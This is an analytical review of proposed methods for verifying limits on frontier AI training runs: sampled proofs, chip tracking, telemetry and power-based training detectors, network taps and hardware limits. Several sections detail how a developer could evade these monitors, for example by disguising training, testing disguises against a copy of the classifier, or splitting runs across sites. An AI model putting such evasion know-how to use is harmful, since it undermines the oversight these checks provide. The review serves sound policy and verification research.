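*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that the Prover does not have to prove the whole run. Before training, the Prover would publish a hash of its training procedure, data and starting weights. During the run, its GPUs would hash intermediate results at every step, and separate devices would record traffic between the servers. An auditor would later pick a random step, and the Prover would repeat that step and prove that it matched these records.

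The saving depends on how much a proof costs. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself, which would bring the cost of the example run to $28 trillion. The table shows the cost of proving a few of that run's 900,000 steps at different overheads. The last row uses Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate for a $100 million run.

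| | 10 steps proved | 300 steps proved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection if 1% of steps are false | 10% | 95% |
| Cost at 500,000 times the original step | 5.6 times the run | 167 times the run |
| Cost at 1,000 times the original step | 1.1% of the run | 33% of the run |
| Cost at $14,000 per step | 0.14% of the run | 4.2% of the run |

The number of steps a verifier must check for a given confidence does not grow with the length of the run, so sampling saves the most work on the largest runs. Like segment re-execution, sampling can easily miss cheating confined to a few steps.

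Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reach $14,000 by also sampling within each step. The quick test with a random column fails on GPU results because its two sides round differently, so their proof recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each result. If 1% of the entries are wrong, these checks have about a 10^−20 chance of missing the error, by the same calculation as for sampled segments. If only one entry in 100,000 is wrong, they miss it about 95% of the time. A typical result in their example has 34 million entries, so checking 4,605 of them cuts the work for that result about 7,300-fold. They put the overall saving at 82,000-fold, but the table sizes they list give only about 9,000-fold.

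They estimate that 10,000 small checks and several hundred larger ones, including ten full steps, would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million run. Preparing for the checks would add 2–10% to the cost of training. Most of that comes from making the run exactly repeatable, which added 1.6–8.2% when they measured it on a model with 7 billion weights.

The cost of the proofs is an estimate, since nobody has built the system. The $14,000 figure assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens, but each step of the example run processes 50 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments to the weights, the riskiest part of their plan. As of June 2026, nobody had proved it in a GPU's own arithmetic for a language model of even a million weights. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token,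 both of which are common at the frontier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

The two 2026 papers disagree less than they appear to. Liang and colleagues are right that proving every step takes far too much computation, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by proving only a sample. Sampling makes the idea plausible only if proving each step takes far less computation than it does in existing systems. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan until they mature, which seems reasonable while the hardest component does not exist.

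### What the answers give away

A single pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit, but the Verifier can combine many answers. If it is allowed to ask whether a model scores above any chosen number on a 100-point test, seven questions are enough to find the score. Similar questions about settings or data could gradually reveal a training method. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number, which would make it harder to use the secret tests that Shavit suggests.

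A failed check can expose more of the Prover's information, because the Prover may have to open its files to clear itself. Cankaya points out that a mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a random hardware error. If 0.5% of honest segments failed, checking one segment for each of the 46,000 snapshots a year would produce 230 false alarms. A dishonest Verifier might also provoke failures to see more of the Prover's files. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on an investigation that reveals information in stages and ends by determining whether the cause was error or malice.

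The records themselves also reveal facts about a run. The number of hashed examples gives a rough size for the dataset. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a rival that knows a run used 10^26 FLOPs and 45 trillion tokens can work out that about 370 billion weights were active for each token. A dated list of run sizes would show how a developer divides its computing between experiments and its main model. Rivals that see a series of steadily larger test runs could infer that a major run is coming.

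Zero-knowledge proofs also reveal some information. Cankaya notes that most current systems for AI models require the Prover to publish the model's architecture, such as the number of layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the architecture private except for the number of layers and the approximate scale, which they expect regulators to require anyway. Their design also lets a Prover publish limits on a run's total FLOPs and tokens, but tight limits would again reveal the model's size.

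The Prover can avoid publishing long lists of hashes by using a Merkle root, a single hash that represents a whole list and lets the owner later prove that an item was on it. The neutral cluster could also report only whether every run behind the sampled snapshots stayed below H, without giving the runs' sizes. That would be enough to verify a ceiling on training compute, but a duty to report large runs requires the Prover to disclose at least that they took place.

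## Chips and computations that the system would miss

Snapshots, transcripts and replays help only with chips that inspectors can select. A run stays hidden if its chips are missing from the chip directory or are exempt from logging their weights.

### From the factory to the chip directory

Shavit considers a directory feasible because few factories can make AI chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen in the world could work at 14 nanometres or below, the level of detail that efficient AI chips need. A group of governments would follow each chip from there, in roughly these steps:

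1. Monitors count each factory's output, for example by continuously filming the key machines.
2. Secure transport takes the finished silicon wafers to the plants that cut and package them.
3. Each holder is responsible for what it received. If wafers or chips go missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for them.
4. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its serial number to that owner.
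5. The owner reports any resale or damage, and random inspections check that the listed owner still has the chip.

The chips listed in the directory and those it records as destroyed should add up to the factory count. Step 2 is harder to monitor than step 1 because there are more packaging plants than factories. A secret factory would make the count too low, but it would need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and governments can track sales of these machines.

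No such system exists yet. US export controls come closest, but Ansari points out that they depend on capabilities they do not provide, such as confirming who uses a chip after its sale and detecting shipments through third countries. Location checks could fill part of this gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia had built technology to verify a chip's location. It also cites a House committee's March 2026 approval of the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported chips. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could falsify its location, so location checks need much the same hardware security as snapshots.

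### Chips already sold

A directory that starts at the factory does not cover chips that left before the directory began. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI. None of these chips has snapshot firmware. An update might add it to the H100, but many older chips lack the necessary hardware. In 2023, when hundreds of thousands of AI chips had been sold, Shavit warned that governments might be unable to upgrade some of them or even find them.

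Finding old chips is the more urgent task, because a Verifier that knows where a chip is can have inspectors watch it in person. To locate existing chips, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and mandatory reports with intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start before any agreement exists, by tracking resales of H100s and offering universities and small companies tax incentives to move their chips into large data centres.

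Chips sold before the firmware arrives will make up a shrinking share of total AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, the older chips' share will fall to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. But their number will fall only as they wear out, and the working ones can still train whatever they could train before. They will become less of a threat only if the models that worry governments keep needing more compute.

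### Smuggled chips and chips from other factories

Smugglers already get chips past existing tracking easily. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first took indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Assuming that outsiders discover about a quarter of smuggling, this gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000. The two results are not fully independent, because the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. The detection rate is also largely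 a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. A directory would make this kind of comparison routine, but it would not show where the other 50,000 or so GPUs had gone. In Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of them reached China.

Later evidence points to continued losses. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an October 2026 indictment accusing a Californian business of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork. In cases like this, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

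Bringing these chips into China broke American export law, not an agreement on AI training. If China joined such an agreement, it could declare them, and they would be listed in the directory like any others. But a government that intended to cheat could leave some undeclared, and the United States would have only a rough idea of how many there were.

China also makes its own AI chips. If smuggled chips are a third of its computing power, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, or 10% of the world's stock. An agreement without China would miss all of these and every chip its factories made later. If China joined, monitors would need access to factories that the Chinese government regards as strategic. Scher and colleagues build their draft around the United States and China partly because a treaty that left out either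 country would not hold for long.

### Consumer graphics cards

The proposal leaves gaming cards out of the directory mainly because they exchange data slowly, and training a large model requires chips to exchange large tables of numbers at every step. An H100 can send and receive 900 GB per second over its links to other chips, compared with 64 GB per second for Nvidia's RTX 4090. Nvidia's licence terms also restrict the use of gaming cards in data centres. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that delays and limited memory make a group of small chips far less useful than their combined speed suggests.

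Yet the servers in the October indictment allegedly contained RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 cards alongside A100s and H100s. This suggests that buyers of restricted AI hardware find the RTX cards worth having, though it doesn't show that anybody trained a large model on them. Shavit foresaw that training on such cards might become practical and suggested three responses: searching for the data centres, regulating the fast network switches that would connect the cards, or permanently attaching a processor that could log snapshots. All three would extend the system well beyond its original scope.

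### The smallest run the system can rule out

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much computing power China could hide under Plan A, the group's 2026 proposal for a US–China agreement to slow AI development. It assumed that China begins diverting chips one year before the agreement and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The often-quoted 0.1% is the optimistic end of this range. The range is an 80% confidence interval, so even on the project's own assumptions there is a one in five chance that the true share lies outside it.

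Even 0.1% is a lot of computing. Of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, it is 20,000 chips. In 90 days at full speed, they could perform

20,000 × 8.64 × 10^19 × 90 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOPs.

This exceeds the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws, so a Verifier could inspect every listed chip, find nothing, and still be unable to rule out a run of that size. The table gives the same calculation for other hidden stocks of chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double the figures.

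| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | Largest 90-day run, full speed | Largest 90-day run, 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 20 million | 20,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 1.4% of 20 million | 280,000 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 8.7 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 660,000 | 5.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

To rule out a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOPs, a Verifier would have to be sure that nobody had more than 12,860 hidden chips. That is 0.06% of 20 million chips, and 0.02% of the 52 million that the world may have by the end of 2026. As the total grows, a fixed limit on training compute becomes harder to verify each year, even if the hidden share stays constant. A Prover can also do about four times as much computation with the same chips by running them for a year instead of 90 days.

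The last row assumes that one organisation controls all the smuggled chips, which is unlikely without a government behind it. A seller quoted in the press said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. A company with 300 hidden H100s could perform at most 2.3 × 10^24 FLOPs in 90 days, far below the thresholds in current law. So the floor is much lower for a regulator that worries about ordinary companies than for a state that suspects another state of collecting chips.

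A system of this kind cannot verify compliance with very low limits. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOPs, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, needs only 129 H100s, and even the optimistic estimate of hidden chips is 155 times that number. The draft therefore relies on intelligence work and whistleblowers to find secret projects.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no way to reliably find every cluster as small as about eight H100s. Such clusters can't train a frontier model, but they are useful for research. Scher cites an earlier finding that developers had worked out around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than a cluster of this size provides. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, so undetectable research would make hidden chips more dangerous over time. However, many ideas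 that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and a secret project would need more chips to find out which ones fail.

### Chips that would not log weights

AI chips can also run other calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network. Requiring every chip to save weights makes no sense for programs that don't have weights. Shavit would also like to exempt some chips for teaching and small-scale research, where compliance might cost more than the work.

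Until someone can reliably identify large-scale training, Shavit accepts a weaker guarantee, which is only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the Prover opened to monitoring. The Verifier would then use whatever leverage it has to get the Prover to open more chips over time.

This guarantee depends on how tightly exemptions are limited. A company with 2 million H100s that exempts 1% of them has 20,000 chips outside the system, as in the worked example above, and could use them to exceed 10^26 FLOPs in 90 days. Unlike with hidden chips, the Verifier knows how many exempted chips there are and who owns them, so it can calculate the largest run they could perform and refuse further exemptions.

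It could also require exempted chips to stay in small groups without fast connections. Shavit suggests this restriction but leaves open how inspectors would later check the way a data centre had connected its chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on its simpler limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Running at full speed, that many chips would need 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOPs.

Two other ideas would reduce the need for exemptions. Companies that make compilers, which turn source code into chip instructions, could sign programs that do something other than AI training. Or every chip could occasionally save a copy of its memory and code, whatever it was running, and inspectors could later determine which copies came from a large training run.

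Chips that serve finished AI models to customers also hold weights, so they can save snapshots like any others. These snapshots are easier to check than those from training, because serving a model doesn't change its weights. The stored shard should be identical to part of a declared model, with no allowance for rounding. Companies often store weights at lower precision to save memory, so the Prover would have to declare each version it serves. There seems to be little reason to exempt these chips, and exempting them would leave a large gap, because they are numerous and have the same fast connections as chips used for training.

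### Telling training from other work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to recognise training from signals that the chip already provides. It uses nine standard counters on Nvidia GPUs, which report how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the host. Reading the counters once a second does not measurably slow the chip, and it reveals nothing directly about the weights or data.

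The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours and cover 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, one of Nvidia's newer data-centre chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 designed to look like other work. Another 352 ran finished models, and the remaining 185 did other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

A program then divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of a set of decision trees, used these statistics to predict whether the chip was training. It was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of other work. When the work was undisguised, it was also over 99% accurate on a type of GPU absent from its training data.

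A simpler test, based only on the amount of arithmetic done per byte of memory traffic, would not have been enough. Rahman and Tajdari compared this ratio across 286 ways of running models without training them, and about 35% fell within the range typical of training. Changes over time, such as the rhythm of repeated training steps, distinguished training from these other uses.

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they invented new ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing classifier recognised it, and retrained the classifier. The last column shows how well the retrained classifier recognised a type of disguise left out of its training data.

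| Round | Type of disguise | Recognised before retraining | Recognised when new to the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uneven or reduced use of the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Less memory, or imitation of other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed with ordinary model use | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Activity shifted between GPUs | 71–100% | over 99% |
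| 5 | Disguises built with full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The classifier always recognised a disguise it had seen before, but the first attempt at a new one often succeeded. A covert adversary would have to worry that the Verifier keeps the recordings and checks them again with a later classifier. But the adversary could test its disguise privately against its own copy of the classifier, as in the fifth round, and start only when the disguise worked.

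The results for several GPUs are more encouraging, because large runs need many chips and the exchange of data between them is hard to hide. Training also requires calculating adjustments to the weights, which takes about twice as much computing as running the model on the same text. A Prover can spread this extra work out or do less training, but it can't avoid the work entirely.

The tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, all made by Nvidia, and the training runs used models of up to 70 billion weights. The disguises were written in a standard programming framework, not custom low-level code. The data also lacked some common kinds of work, such as serving a model to many users at once. Results on eight chips may carry over to 13,000, as Rahman and Tajdari expect, but nobody has shown this.

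If 100,000 exempted chips all did work other than training, about 3,100 would trigger false alarms in any given window. A Verifier should not accuse anyone on the basis of such an alarm, but the firmware could respond to several alarms in a row by saving a snapshot, which requires only a short pause.

The classifier also depends on accurate counter readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the owner cannot alter the readings, replace them on the way to the Verifier, or change the monitoring software. Snapshots need nearly the same protections, so a Prover that could defeat one mechanism on a chip could probably defeat the other. Devices outside the chip that measure power or current would be more independent.

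Recognising training is a small part of verification. It can help check chips that are exempt because they supposedly do no training, but not chips reserved for small research projects, which train models legitimately. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse facts, such as total training FLOPs or the share of computing used for training, reveal too little to stop covert development. Unlike a snapshot, nine counters cannot link a chip to a particular training run.

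### When training looks like serving a model

The proposal dates from when most training compute went into learning from a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. Generating those attempts is the same computation as answering customers, so the nine counters probably cannot distinguish the two.

Snapshots can still catch a reinforcement learning run. A chip that generates attempts holds the latest version of the model in training, so its snapshot contains a shard that matches no finished model the Prover has declared. The Prover would need a transcript that explains where this version came from, although such transcripts are weaker evidence in reinforcement learning. Producing text one token at a time also leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so the run needs more chips than you would expect from its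 FLOPs, which makes it more likely that the sample includes one of them.

All this fails if chips that serve models are exempt. A Prover could then generate attempts on chips it had declared as serving customers, and update the weights on a small number of hidden chips.

Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. For a rough estimate, suppose the model generates ten attempts of equal length for each one the developer trains on. Each training token then requires 20 operations per weight for generation and six for the update, so updates account for 23% of the total. The 20,000 hidden chips from the earlier example could perform 1.6 × 10^26 FLOPs of updates in 90 days, enough for a run of 6.7 × 10^26 FLOPs including generation. The optimistic hidden share would therefore be enough for a run larger than Grok 4's.

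The size threshold has to count generation for the same reason. With this ratio, a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOPs contains only 9.2 × 10^25 FLOPs of updates, so it would fall below a limit of 10^26 if only updates counted. The count should include discarded attempts, because the developer needed them to find the useful ones. As with other fine-tuning, it should also include the compute used to train the starting model.

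### Training spread over many sites

Newer training methods need much less communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained this way using 20 copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Compression reduced each update 146-fold, from 288 GB to about 2 GB, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in 16 seconds.

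Spreading chips across sites does not help the Prover if they are all in the directory, because inspectors choose chips by serial number rather than by building. Shavit states that the framework covers runs divided among several data centres or cloud companies. A Prover could try to declare each site's share as a separate small run, but replay should expose this, because whenever the sites exchange updates, each site's copy of the model changes in ways that the site's own data do not explain.

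The threshold must apply to the whole run, across all sites, owners and cloud providers. Twenty sites that each perform 10^25 FLOPs on copies of the same model have together carried out a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOPs. Rahman and Tajdari describe how a customer could split a run between cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report it. Worldwide sampling avoids this problem, both for cloud providers and for any other owners who share a run.

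Distributed training weakens the system more when the chips are outside the directory. It lets a Prover use hidden chips without gathering them in one conspicuous building, and it weakens the argument that slow links make gaming cards unsuitable. The main remaining obstacle is memory. At 12 bytes per weight for the model and its optimizer state, Covenant-72B takes up 864 GB, which would fill 27 RTX 5090s with 32 GB each and leave no room for the calculations. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB in total, enough in principle for a model of about 100 billion weights, but a trillion-weight model needs 150 H100s.

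The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore offers less protection than it seems. Nine clusters of that size, linked over the internet and working at full speed without losses, could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOPs in 90 days. Reaching 10^26 would take more than 800 clusters, and nobody has publicly shown that decentralised training works well with that many copies of a model or at the size of frontier models. Scher names decentralised training as an example of research that an agreement might prohibit because progress would endanger verification.

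## Monitoring from outside the chip

With snapshots, the chip that trains the model also produces the evidence about it. Off-chip monitoring instead uses devices outside the AI chip, such as power meters and network taps (which copy the data passing through a cable), to record signs of what the chip is doing. The Verifier compares these records with what the Prover has declared. This way, the Verifier doesn't need to trust the chip's firmware or its maker, but the evidence is less direct.

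| | Weight snapshots | Network taps | Power and current meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Verifier must trust | The AI chip and its firmware | The taps | The meters |
| What they record | Part of the model's weights | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a data centre | Electricity use over time |
| Use with existing chips | Only if the chip can run snapshot firmware securely | Yes, except on the links closest to the chip | Yes |

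Like snapshots, taps and meters reveal nothing about chips that the Verifier hasn't found.

### Six approaches to verification

Baker and colleagues group the ways of verifying rules on large-scale AI into six approaches:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which snapshots depend on
2. Network taps
3. Analog sensors, which measure quantities such as power or temperature
4. Whistleblower programmes
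5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence work

They argue that each approach could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. To do so, it would have to confirm that declared work took place as described, check that it follows the rules, rule out undeclared work on known chips, and find hidden chips. A power meter can't do all of this, so the third approach also includes replaying declared work on trusted computers and tracking chips from the factory.

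Baker and colleagues rate on-chip features as the most informative, because the other approaches have to infer a chip's activity from outside or from what people disclose. On-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they have the most severe security problems of the three technical approaches, partly because engineers have to balance an AI chip's security against its speed and release date, whereas they can design a separate device for security alone.

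Baker and colleagues rank the approaches by readiness but do not estimate how many years each would take. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation and have precedents in other fields. Taps and sensors need further research, and someone has to manufacture and install them. On-chip features may not be robust enough until later, after states have begun with methods that are easier to set up.

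The three approaches that rely on people could also expose attempts to defeat the technical ones. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 listed 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254. A Prover that wanted to disable snapshots would need hardware specialists as well as AI researchers, and any of them might reveal the plan. This protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know about a run.

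Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Four include on-chip verification, and the same four also include off-chip verification.

### Recording traffic and replaying part of it

A network tap becomes much more useful if the Verifier can check whether the declared program would have produced the recorded data. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Prover declares which program a group of chips is running, such as a particular finished model.
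2. Taps record the data that enters and leaves the group, or hashes of that data.
3. The Verifier later picks a random part of the record.
4. Trusted computers run the declared program on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs.

The results have to match data that a separate device captured while the chips were working. If they don't match, the chips may have been doing something else. Segment re-execution instead compares its results with checkpoints supplied by the Prover.

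The closer a tap is to the chip, the more it can record and the harder it is to install. Direct links between chips carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections, and manufacturers package the chip's memory together with the chip. Baker and colleagues expect tapping these links to require redesigned hardware. Links between servers carry around 100 GB per second, which would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so a tap there would have to record a random sample or process the data immediately. Taps between the data centre and the outside world are the easiest to install, but they miss traffic that stays inside the data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. Encryption can also make recorded traffic useless unless the Prover shares the key.

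Replay works best when the chips are serving a finished model. The Prover has to record the random seeds, and the trusted computers may have to rerun whole batches of requests, because in some models the other requests in a batch affect which part of the network processes a given one. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible here. *DiFR* (Karvonen, 2025) presents a check that also works when small numerical differences remain. In one test, the Prover had secretly reduced a model's weights to 4-bit precision. Given just two output tokens, the check ranked a random output from the altered model as more suspicious than a random honest one over 99.9% of the time.

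Doing the same for training is harder. Baker and colleagues write that no one has yet solved the problem of using the data exchanged between chips to show that a cluster ran only the declared code.

Engineers have begun to test these methods on real hardware. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen's check on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

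### Fingerprinting all traffic at the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device in 2026 that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. It would sit on every cable to the outside world and do three things:

- It hashes the contents of each message and sends the hash to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the message itself.
- It rewrites parts of the message's addressing information and evens out its timing, because either could carry a hidden signal. Some of the replacement values have to be random, so the two sides generate them jointly in a way that neither can control.
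- It gives the Prover a copy of everything the Verifier receives, using the same kind of glass-fibre splitter as the three-cluster design, so the Prover can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

The Verifier later picks hashes at random, and the Prover must load the matching messages into a secure facility for replay. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 picks give a 96% chance of finding at least one, by the same calculation as for sampled segments. This holds however much traffic the data centre has.

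The work presents a design and cost estimates but does not test a finished device. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months from fairly cheap parts. They intend the design for sites with 100,000 AI chips or more, but they have not yet shown whether it can handle the traffic at that scale or how much hidden data would still get through.

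The device is meant to stop the results of a forbidden run from leaving unnoticed, but it does not directly prevent the run. If the Prover sent the finished model out through the cable, the Verifier could demand an explanation for the data. If the Prover instead used the model to answer customers, the answers would not match those of the declared model. Someone could still carry the model out on a drive, so the data centre also needs physical monitoring. The design mainly covers text that customers exchange with a model, and it does not prevent hidden messages in their requests.

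### The rhythm of training in a power meter

Electricity use can reveal training without any access to the data. In each training step, the chips use a lot of power to calculate, then less to exchange results. In many large runs, this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply could detect this cycle.

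The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. An overheating chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours, and a test for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

In a test on data from a simulated data centre, one main job, either a large training run or a model serving customers, accounted for 90% of the AI chips' peak power. Small training runs accounted for the rest. Using five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96% of the large runs and raised a false alarm in 1% of the cases without one. The meter had to take only two readings per second.

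The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, and the strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the monitor still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

If each of the 288 five-minute windows in a day gave an independent 27% chance of detection, monitoring would catch almost every run within a day. It missed up to 13%, which suggests that some runs stay hard to detect throughout. If so, several more days of monitoring might not catch them either.

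This disguise makes the model learn less from each calculation, though it doesn't slow the chips down. In small-scale tests, training needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same loss. If that held for the $56 million example run, hiding the run from the meter would raise its cost to between $108 million and $206 million.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results:

- The method detects a regular rhythm, not training as such, so other work with a similar cycle also triggers it.
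- The main tests assume that the power equipment between the chips and the meter leaves the signal unchanged. Operators have their own reasons to smooth out large swings in demand, which can strain the grid.
- A hidden run may use only a small part of a data centre. If the company in the earlier example kept all 100,000 of its chips at one site, its run on 10,000 of them would account for about a tenth of the power, not nine tenths. Meters on individual racks would separate it from other work, but the Verifier would need many more of them.
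- Larger steps take longer. The simulated steps lasted roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds. The example run of 900,000 steps in 90 days would take 8.6 seconds per step, so the Verifier would have to search for slower rhythms too.

### The current drawn by one chip

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses measurements from a single Nvidia H200. A probe clamped around the chip's supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings per second.

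Classifiers that learn from labelled examples of training, like Rahman and Tajdari's, can fail when training is disguised in a new way. Kimpson reports that another, by Gargiulo and Kulp, detected only 48% to 88% of one disguised type of training, until a second test raised this to at least 98%. Kimpson's monitor instead learned only what the declared work looks like, which was generating text, reading prompts and idling, and it flagged everything else. To escape it, hidden training has to resemble the declared work, not just differ from ordinary training.

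The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 short episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of a model, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. The true rate could be quite different, since this estimate rests on a single alarm. Still, a Verifier with a monitor on every chip would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from many chips, which a large run would produce.

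The method also depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. If inspectors leave a declared activity out of the recordings, the monitor raises an alarm when it occurs. When the reference recordings contained no idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which a Verifier would notice immediately. Secret training by the Prover during the reference recordings is a worse problem, because the monitor may then classify training as normal. In one test, training made up only 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, and the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work.

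The Verifier therefore has to either control what the chip runs during these recordings or make them on its own chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The second option works only if the patterns carry over to the Prover's chips. Kimpson's experiment does not show whether they would, because it used one chip. It also used a model with 168 million weights and disguises that were not designed to defeat this monitor.

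### What electricity use can and cannot show

Power and current measurements can show that training probably took place, or that a chip did something other than its declared work. They do not show which model was trained, on what data, or from which starting weights. A chip would probably draw almost the same current in two runs that used the same code but different text.

Monitoring from outside the chip may be enough to verify some rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of mechanisms for verifying AI agreements points out that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. If states ban large training runs, they need a way to check claims that certain chips only run finished models. Detecting training on those chips from outside would contradict such a claim.

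A limit of 10^26 FLOPs is harder to verify because smaller runs remain legal, so the Verifier has to measure how much training took place as well as detect it. Baker and colleagues propose estimating the chips' total computation from sensor readings and comparing it with the computation required for the declared work. The Verifier measures the latter by replaying a sample of that work. A large gap suggests undeclared work. The Verifier also has to check the declared code for useless calculations, which a Prover could add to close the gap.

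Even a small error in this comparison matters for a large company. If the estimate for 2 million H100s were off by 5%, the work of 100,000 chips could go unexplained. At full speed, those chips could perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOPs in 90 days. Baker and colleagues therefore consider off-chip methods most suitable when a small share of undeclared computing matters little.

### Making training harder

Governments could also restrict the hardware to make it poorly suited to training. Such restrictions do not record what a Prover trained, but they could give governments more time. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on the speed of connections between chips.

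These limits rely on chips exchanging far more data when they train a model than when they serve one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack with the power of 100 H100s receives about 20 KB of text per second when it serves customers. A limit of 100 KB per second would leave room for this, but sending 10 GB of adjustments to another rack would take 28 hours, and ordinary training requires thousands of such exchanges. The limit would slow training less if the method communicates less. For example, each compressed 2 GB update of Covenant-72B would take about five and a half hours.

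Memory wipes remove hidden models that have built up on a server. The chips fill their memory with data calculated from a seed, and the Verifier asks random chips to return parts of it quickly. If the memory contains this data, it has no room for anything else, and the Prover can then reload the declared model. The wipe has to be almost complete, because a 1 GB hidden model would take up only 0.005% of the memory of 100 chips with 192 GB each.

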